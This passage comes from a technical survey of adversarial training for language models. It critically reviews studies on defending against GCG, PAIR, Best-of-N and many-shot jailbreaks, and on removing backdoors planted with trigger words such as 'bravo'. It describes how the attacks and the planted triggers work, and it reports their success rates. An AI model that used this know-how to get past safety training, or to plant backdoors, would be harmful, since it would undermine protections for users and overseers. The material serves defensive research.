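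away from the old one. The ball would need a radius of 94% of the state's own length, which is hardly a small perturbation.

Balls that large would also overlap for many pairs of documents that need different answers, since two states of length 10 at right angles to each other are only about 14.1 apart.

Even a search that reached the overwritten state would be of limited use. If the fact is gone from the state and the model has no attention layers, the later layers can't be trained to recover it. The model has to learn to protect the fact while it reads the phrase, so the adversary should act on the inserted tokens or on the step sizes they produce. Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to remember the first word of a sequence whatever words came next, which shows that such protection can be learned on a toy task.

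### Longer texts

Recurrent models can also perform worse on texts longer than those they were trained on. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, attribute this to states that did not occur during training. In a small Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the state's values almost doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192. The models that failed depended too heavily on the earliest tokens, so this problem is different from losing earlier information from the state.

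Their remedy is to continue training from a starting state other than zero. They compared random noise of a fixed size, noise with the mean and variance of real final states, the model's final state after an unrelated text, and its state after the preceding part of the same text. With either of the last two, 100 training steps were enough for all the Mamba-2 models they tested to handle 32,000 tokens.

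Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that the starting states need to resemble those the model reaches on long texts. This is evidence against relying on a round ball, since a ball includes many states that no text produces and may miss the ones that long texts produce. However, they sampled their starting states rather than choosing those that would do the most damage.

### Short training suffixes and long attacks

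An attacker can leave a harmful request to a chat model unchanged and add longer and longer suffixes. Training against long suffixes is slow because the search has to choose more tokens. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training against short ones is enough, and that the training length only has to grow with the square root of the attack length.

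Their theory uses the same kind of one-layer linear transformer as Fu and Wang's later work on embedding perturbations. The prompt contains $N$ clean examples of a linear rule, followed by $M$ examples whose inputs the adversary can each move by up to ε. Training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples and the attack uses $M_{\text{test}}$. The proof simplifies the training in the same way as that later work. It also assumes that both suffix lengths are at most proportional to $N$, that ε grows as the square root of the input dimension $d$, and that the inputs' covariance matrix is bounded. The error under attack is then at most the sum of a term of order $d$, a term of order $d^2/N$ and a last term of order

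$$\left(\frac{N M_{\text{test}}}{M_{\text{train}}^2}\right)^2$$

The square root arises because the last term stays the same if the attack becomes four times as long and the training suffix twice as long.

But the term can stay the same and still be very large. If $M_{\text{train}}$ is $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$, the term is of order $N^2$. To reduce it to a constant, $M_{\text{train}}$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{N M_{\text{test}}}$. Since $N$ is at least of order $M_{\text{test}}$, the training suffix would then have to be about as long as the attack. The more exact bound behind this formula is also always at least four times the error of a model that always outputs zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training on short suffixes gives good protection.

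The experiments are more persuasive. Fu and colleagues trained five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 real tokens, then attacked each model with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of every suffix attack by at least 30%, even at 120 tokens. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

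For GCG, the success rate correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ at above 0.7 on all five models. This confirms that longer attacks are stronger and that longer training suffixes improve robustness. But a law without the square root would probably have passed the same test, because over the 48 combinations of lengths, $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ has a correlation of 0.96 with the plain ratio $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$, and of 0.83 with $1/M_{\text{train}}$, which ignores the attack length.

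The pattern was less consistent for attacks not used in training. On Llama-3-8B, none of the other four suffix attacks showed a significant correlation. For two of them, AmpleGCG and a version of AutoDAN, training had reduced success to nearly zero on most models, which left little variation to explain.

Longer training suffixes also did little against PAIR, which rewrites the request instead of adding a suffix. On Vicuna-7B, PAIR succeeded 84% of the time before training, 42% after training with 20-token suffixes and 55% with 50-token suffixes. Many-shot attacks, which fill a long prompt with examples of compliance, can be far longer than the 120 tokens in these tests. They may also violate the theorem's assumption that the length of the added text is at most proportional to that of the original prompt.

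## Robustness to changes in the data distribution

Adversarial training prepares a model for disturbances of the examples it trains on. In use, a model also receives inputs unlike any of those examples, such as a jailbreak in a new style or the trigger of a backdoor. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, claim that training a model against worst-case perturbations of its hidden states can protect it from such failures even if nobody thought to include them in the training examples. They perturb the hidden states only during training, not because they expect an attacker to reach them, and they test the model on ordinary text of a kind it has not seen.

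Their reason is that hidden layers encode concepts more compactly than inputs do. Thousands of differently worded requests for the same harmful thing may activate the same few features, so one perturbation along those features could represent all of those requests. By the relaxation argument, a large enough ball contains the dangerous state. If the layer encodes concepts compactly, that ball may be small enough to exclude states that need a different answer.

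To state this condition precisely, let $a$ be the distance, at the chosen layer, from a training input to an unseen input that needs the same answer, and let $b$ be the distance from the training input to the nearest input that needs a different one. A ball of radius $\rho$ around the training input contains the unseen input if $\rho \ge a$, and it stays clear of an equal ball around the other input if $\rho < b/2$. A suitable radius therefore exists only when $a < b/2$. For example, if a reworded request is 20 away in the embeddings and a harmless request with similar words is 12 away, no radius works. If those distances are 3 and 12 a few layers up, any radius from 3 to just under 6 works. Casper and colleagues did not measure these distances, so their experiments test whether the method works but not whether it works for this reason.

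### A classifier with planted errors

In the first text experiment, Casper and colleagues used DeBERTa, a transformer encoder with 24 layers, to identify passages that describe someone being injured. They began by planting eight backdoors in the training data, each a mislabelled sentence repeated 250 times. One began "They were all killed in the AI incident" and was labelled as describing no injury.

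They then fine-tuned the model on clean data while applying one of three perturbations: a random one at layer 3, a worst-case one at the embeddings, or a worst-case one at layer 3. An untargeted adversary found the worst-case perturbations using projected gradient descent (PGD). The random perturbations were as large as the worst-case ones at layer 3, so comparing those two conditions shows whether the search matters. Comparing the two worst-case conditions shows whether depth matters.

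The tests covered clean passages, the eight planted sentences, and passages, unseen in training, that people had written to fool earlier classifiers. For each method, Casper and colleagues trained with several budgets, tested several checkpoints from each run, and plotted robustness against clean performance. The outer edge of the points is the trade-off curve, which shows the best robustness at each level of clean performance.

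Latent training improved the area under this curve by 1.1% more than embedding training for the human-written attacks, and by 1.0% more for the planted sentences. It did best in the middle of the curve, where neither clean performance nor robustness suffers much. Elsewhere, embedding or even random perturbations sometimes did better.

Even this small advantage may partly reflect how the researchers chose the settings. They tried many layers and kept one with high clean and robust performance, and their published comparison of layers uses the same human-written attacks as the main test. A developer couldn't choose a layer this way for attacks they hadn't foreseen. The trade-off curve has a similar problem, because it keeps only the best checkpoints from many runs. A method with erratic results will produce some very good checkpoints by luck, and Casper and colleagues found latent training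 less predictable than embedding training.

The choice of layer also doesn't fit well with the reason given for the claim. Casper and colleagues say that representations become gradually more abstract with depth, which would favour perturbing a fairly deep layer. But the best layer to perturb was the third of 24, and most of the other good ones were also early. Merzouk and colleagues found that middle layers worked best in a chat model, but they used a targeted adversary and trained on statements about personality.

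To keep the perturbed states relevant, the program clipped every activation to the range of unperturbed activations across all neurons in the current batch. This limit is loose because the adversary could still raise a neuron's normally low activation to the level of the most active neuron if the perturbation budget allowed it. Casper and colleagues also tried scaling each neuron's perturbation by its standard deviation and found no clear difference.

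### Backdoors in a chat model

The second text experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat, with latent perturbations at layer 4 of 32. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. They planted eight backdoors, each in 25 of the desirable examples, so that a keyword such as "bravo" triggered a fixed nonsense sentence. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples under each kind of perturbation. A method does well if it raises the loss on the undesirable text and the nonsense sentences while keeping the loss on desirable text low.

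The experiment ran twice, on different data. On BeaverTails, a set of answers labelled harmful or harmless, latent training was better than embedding training at making the model forget harmful text but worse at removing the backdoors. On Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected chat answers, latent training was better at removing the backdoors. The two methods hardly differed in how well they made the model forget the rejected answers, probably because those answers resembled the preferred ones too closely. Since both runs used the same eight backdoors, the reversal in backdoor removal must come from the rest of the data or from chance.

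At some settings, all three methods entrenched the backdoors, so that the model gave the nonsense sentences a higher probability than before. Random perturbations did this too, so the adversary may not be the cause. Further training on clean text might be enough to cause it. Plain fine-tuning would have tested this, but it wasn't one of the three methods.

Sheshadri and colleagues later had much more success against backdoors with targeted latent training, but they directed their adversary towards a specified kind of harmful answer. The untargeted adversary here only lowers the probability of a desirable answer. Many perturbations do that, and nothing directs the search towards the hidden state that "bravo" produces. The results on known failures therefore only weakly support the claim about unknown ones.

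The same study found far larger gains for a convolutional image classifier. Latent training improved the area under the curve for unseen attacks by 68% more than input-space training did, but this is only limited evidence about text. Casper and colleagues measured only the chat model's loss and tested no jailbreaks on it, so the experiment doesn't show how often the model would produce harmful answers.

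### Earlier results on new domains

Researchers tested whether embedding perturbations help a model on unfamiliar data before anyone applied latent perturbations to this problem. In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) used embedding perturbations during pre-training, when a model learns from unlabelled text. Their method, ALUM, uses the virtual adversarial objective. They trained BERT normally for 500,000 steps and then with ALUM for another 500,000. To account for ALUM's extra computation, they also trained a BERT model normally for 1.6 million steps.

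MNLI, an inference task, has one test set from the genres in its training data and one from other genres. ALUM was 0.8 points more accurate than the longer normal training on the familiar genres (85.8% against 85.0%) and 1.3 points more accurate on the new ones (86.1% against 84.8%). It also beat BERT, pre-trained only on Wikipedia for a million normal steps, by 0.8 to 2.3 points at recognizing biomedical names. Liu and colleagues also report large gains on Adversarial NLI, Adversarial SQuAD and HellaSwag, whose makers chose or altered the test items to defeat earlier models.

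ALUM probably produced these gains by acting as a regulariser that made the model's predictions smoother, as Miyato and colleagues had intended for their LSTMs. Its perturbations can't have covered new text in advance, because they changed each coordinate of an embedding by at most 0.00001, far too little to reach the embedding of another word.

Altinisik and colleagues measured transfer between domains more directly. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews from IMDB or from MR, where the reviews are much shorter, and tested it on Yelp reviews. The table also gives the average success rate of four attacks that replace words in film reviews. Back-translation adds copies of the training reviews that have been machine-translated into another language and back.

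| Training | Yelp accuracy after IMDB (%) | Yelp accuracy after MR (%) | Attack success, IMDB (%) | Attack success, MR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.24 | 87.06 | 63.8 | 62.0 |
| Embeddings, adversarial | 92.11 | 88.16 | 66.2 | 60.5 |
| Embeddings, virtual adversarial | 92.09 | 81.80 | 71.4 | 61.5 |
| Word substitutions (A2T) | 89.97 | 83.62 | 59.5 | 56.1 |
| Back-translation | 91.50 | 87.77 | 41.6 | 56.5 |

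Adversarial embedding perturbations raised accuracy on Yelp by about one point, but they gave little protection against word attacks and made the IMDB model slightly easier to attack. The virtual adversarial objective, which ALUM uses, was less dependable. It helped after training on IMDB but lowered Yelp accuracy by more than five points after training on MR.

Back-translation gave by far the best protection on IMDB without reducing accuracy on Yelp, even though it doesn't search for a worst case. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the IMDB result to the length of the texts, which makes it easier to generate good and varied rewrites. On MR, back-translation was about as good as word substitution. Varied, real rewordings were thus at least as useful here as a worst-case perturbation around the original text.

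Perturbed inputs can also make transfer worse. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, started from the observation that question-answering models often give confident answers to text that people can't make sense of. They damaged passages from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, in four ways: deleting the function words, deleting the question, shuffling the words of each sentence and shuffling the sentences. They then trained models to be uncertain about the damaged versions by minimising

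$$L(\theta) - \sum_{\sigma} \lambda_\sigma H(Y \mid X_\sigma)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's answer to $X_\sigma$, the input $X$ after damage of type $\sigma$, and $\lambda_\sigma$ is the weight given to that type. While adversarial training trains the model to keep the same output after a small change to the input, this method trains it to give a different output after a large change, in the hope that it will learn to use word order and grammar as people do.

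What the models learned about one kind of damage often didn't carry over to another. BERT became as uncertain as possible about passages without a question, with an entropy of 11.9, but its entropy for passages without function words rose only from 3.43 to 3.69. When Shinoda and colleagues then trained on all four kinds together, RoBERTa became uncertain about every kind and kept its score on ordinary SQuAD passages.

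After training on the damaged texts, RoBERTa did no better on five question-answering sets from other domains, and much worse on two of them. Its F1 score fell from 61.8 to 25.3 on Natural Questions and from 30.7 to 14.4 on SearchQA. BERT's scores hardly changed, except for a drop of about two points on Natural Questions. Neither model improved on Adversarial SQuAD. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the damaged texts were too unnatural for the models to learn anything useful about natural ones. RoBERTa may also have learned to rely less on any passage that didn't look like a tidy Wikipedia paragraph, which would explain why the losses were so uneven.

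### New prompts from a diffusion model

Adversarial training perturbs examples that have already been collected. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, consider this the main weakness of current methods. Ideally, training would minimise $R(\theta)$, the average worst-case loss over the true distribution $q$ of prompts and answers, but in practice it replaces $q with a fixed set of examples. A better search for perturbations estimates the worst-case loss more accurately for each of these examples, but it doesn't account for whole kinds of input that are missing from the set.

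Hu and colleagues give two examples of such gaps, citing earlier studies of refusal training and of GPT-4. A request can get past a model's safety training if it is written in the past tense or in a less common language. They did not test either kind of rewording on the models they trained, so their results don't show how well embedding-space training handles them.

To get more varied prompts, Hu and colleagues worked backwards from the harmful answer. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily produce an answer to a prompt but not a prompt for a given answer. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can take the opening of a harmful answer and write a prompt that would plausibly lead to it. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in a standard collection and kept the 16 that drew the most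 harmful answers from the model they wanted to protect, which gave them 1,600 prompts in total. They then ran embedding-space adversarial training on those prompts, with ordinary chat data to keep the model useful. They call the combination distributional adversarial training.

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests from a different collection. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the latent model, and MixAT combines embedding perturbations with token attacks. Best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly scrambled versions of a request, and the diffusion attack uses prompts from the same kind of generator as the new training method. "Any attack" counts a request as broken if at least one attack succeeded, where trying the plain request 1,000 times also counts as an attack. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-looking questions that the model answered.

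| Training | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | Best-of-N (%) | Diffusion prompts (%) | Any attack (%) | Harmless questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Embedding perturbations only | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
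| Both components | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

The third row is direct evidence against a general claim of protection from unforeseen failures. Latent training stopped Best-of-N completely without having used scrambled text, but it gave almost no protection against prompts from a generator not used in its training. Embedding perturbations did little better. Both kinds of training seem to help against prompts that stay close to familiar requests, even badly garbled ones, but to fail against prompts that lead to the same harm in a different way.

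Each component of the new method defends against an attack that the other misses. Training on the diffusion prompts alone reduced the success of further diffusion prompts from 98% to 23% but left Best-of-N at 88%. Training with embedding perturbations alone reduced the success of Best-of-N but left diffusion prompts effective. With both components, 36% of requests remained breakable, compared with 88% with either alone.

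This is less progress towards handling unforeseen failures than it appears, because the model had trained on prompts written by the same diffusion method as the attack, although the test requests came from a different collection. Summing the success rates of the other attacks shows that together they break at most 17% of requests after training on embedding perturbations and at most 18% after the combined method. The combined method's advantage therefore depends entirely on the diffusion attack. A test with translated or past-tense requests would have been more informative.

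Qwen2.5-14B shows the same pattern. At least one attack succeeded for 93% of requests after training on embedding perturbations, 75% after MixAT and 18% after the combined method. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the adversary took 40 steps in the combined method and 20 in ordinary embedding training. The share of harmless questions the model answered fell from 74.8% to 46.4% with the combined method and to 54.4% with embedding perturbations alone.

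### Why the new prompts matter

Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Suppose the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and let η be the average total variation distance between real prompts and diffusion prompts for the same harmful answer. This distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the risk on diffusion prompts, then

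$$|R(\theta) - R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)| \le 2M\eta$$

with $q$ restricted to harmful answers. Two averages of such a loss can never differ by more than $2M$, so the bound is useful only if η is well below 1. With so many possible ways to word a prompt, it may well be close to 1. The theorem also concerns the full distribution of diffusion prompts, while the training used the most effective 16 out of every 1,000.

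That selection made a large difference. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, the model resisted 39% of diffusion attacks rather than 78%, while answering harmless questions at the same rate. With a single effective prompt per behaviour, it resisted 46%. They conclude that the training prompts must come from the part of the distribution that elicits harm. Both sets came from the same generator, so the result also shows that variety alone isn't enough and that the prompts have to exploit a weakness the model still has.

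Increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 also reduced the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless questions answered stayed around 40%. However, the added prompts were only new ways to ask for harms already on the list. The method needs a harmful answer to start from, so it can't supply prompts for a type of harm that its users left out.

Hu and colleagues limit the number of steps in the search for embedding perturbations, but not the size of the perturbations. With no size limit, an exact search for a given harmful answer would find the same worst embeddings from every prompt of the same length, so the choice of training prompts wouldn't matter. The diffusion prompts help because the real search stops after 20 steps, which limits how far it gets from its starting point. Allowing larger perturbations doesn't replace new examples if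 the search never reaches the embeddings of those examples.

### Giving hard examples more weight

Another way to get more out of a fixed set of examples is to weight them unequally. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the usual search for embedding perturbations but change how the losses combine. Ordinary training takes their average. Their method, WARDEN, lets a second adversary shift weight towards examples with a high loss, as long as the new weights stay within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of equal ones. For $n$ examples with losses $L_1, \dots, L_n$, the worst choice of weights is

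$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{L_j/\tau}}$$

where a small τ concentrates the weight on the hardest examples and a large τ makes the weights nearly equal. If three examples have a loss of 0.2 and a fourth has a loss of 2.2, the fourth gets 71% of the weight when τ is 1 and 29% when τ is 10.

The second adversary can only shift weight among prompts in the training set, because the divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives weight to a prompt outside it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks substantially different from those used in training. The method addresses the narrower problem of a model that does well on most of its training examples and badly on a few.

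WARDEN adds the weighting to existing forms of embedding-space training. CAT uses ordinary chat data to keep the model helpful, while CAPO uses a preference loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The table compares equal weights with the version of WARDEN that recomputes τ at every step. Attack success is an average over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The last two columns give the share of 40 simple harmless queries that the model answered.

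| Model and method | Attack success, equal weights (%) | Attack success, WARDEN (%) | Harmless queries, equal weights (%) | Harmless queries, WARDEN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.50 | 6.25 | 90.0 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.62 | 12.13 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.00 | 5.75 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.12 | 20.63 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.63 | 6.50 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
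| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0.00 | 0.13 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.25 | 4.50 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The strongest evidence for the method comes from Mistral with CAPO, where the weighting halved attack success and barely reduced helpfulness. Mistral with CAPO also had the most room for improvement, since so many attacks still succeeded under equal weights. Zephyr's improvement with CAPO is much less impressive, because the model also stopped answering half of the harmless queries. Zhang and colleagues name Llama-3 as the main exception to their good results, but Zephyr with CAPO is a worse exception when judged by answers to harmless queries. On Llama-3, a version of WARDEN that learns τ gradually reduced attack success to zero and answers to harmless queries to 65%.

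The smaller differences may be noise. The evaluation used 40 harmful requests, so when CAT reduced GCG's success rate on Mistral from 32.5% to 17.5%, the difference was six requests. Retraining alone can change the results by more than that. On Llama-3, GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests against the CAT model its developers released, and on 22.5% against the model Zhang and colleagues retrained with the same method.

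Robustness also depends on the strength of the weighting. With CAPO on Mistral, the average attack success rate was 20.6% when the program recomputed τ at every step and 36.9% when it learned τ gradually. When τ stayed fixed, attacks succeeded 53.6% of the time in one setting, more often than with equal weights. Letting the weights move too far from equal also made the model less robust, perhaps because training then concentrated on a few examples.

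### Varied latent perturbations

Latent training could in principle cover more kinds of failure without new prompts if its perturbations were more varied. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that existing latent training is limited because its perturbations don't reproduce the many kinds of behaviour that real jailbreaks cause. The proposed method learns several perturbations that change the model's behaviour strongly and in different ways. It doesn't need anyone to specify a harmful answer, whereas targeted latent training can only look for failures that someone has described.

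The paper reports better resistance to jailbreaks with few needless refusals. It also reports that the perturbations span many independent directions in the hidden space and lead to outputs with varied meanings, so they aren't just stronger versions of one attack. But this variety is easier to establish than coverage of unseen failures, because perturbations can differ greatly from one another and still all miss the hidden state that an unfamiliar prompt produces, especially if nothing in training pushed the search in that direction.
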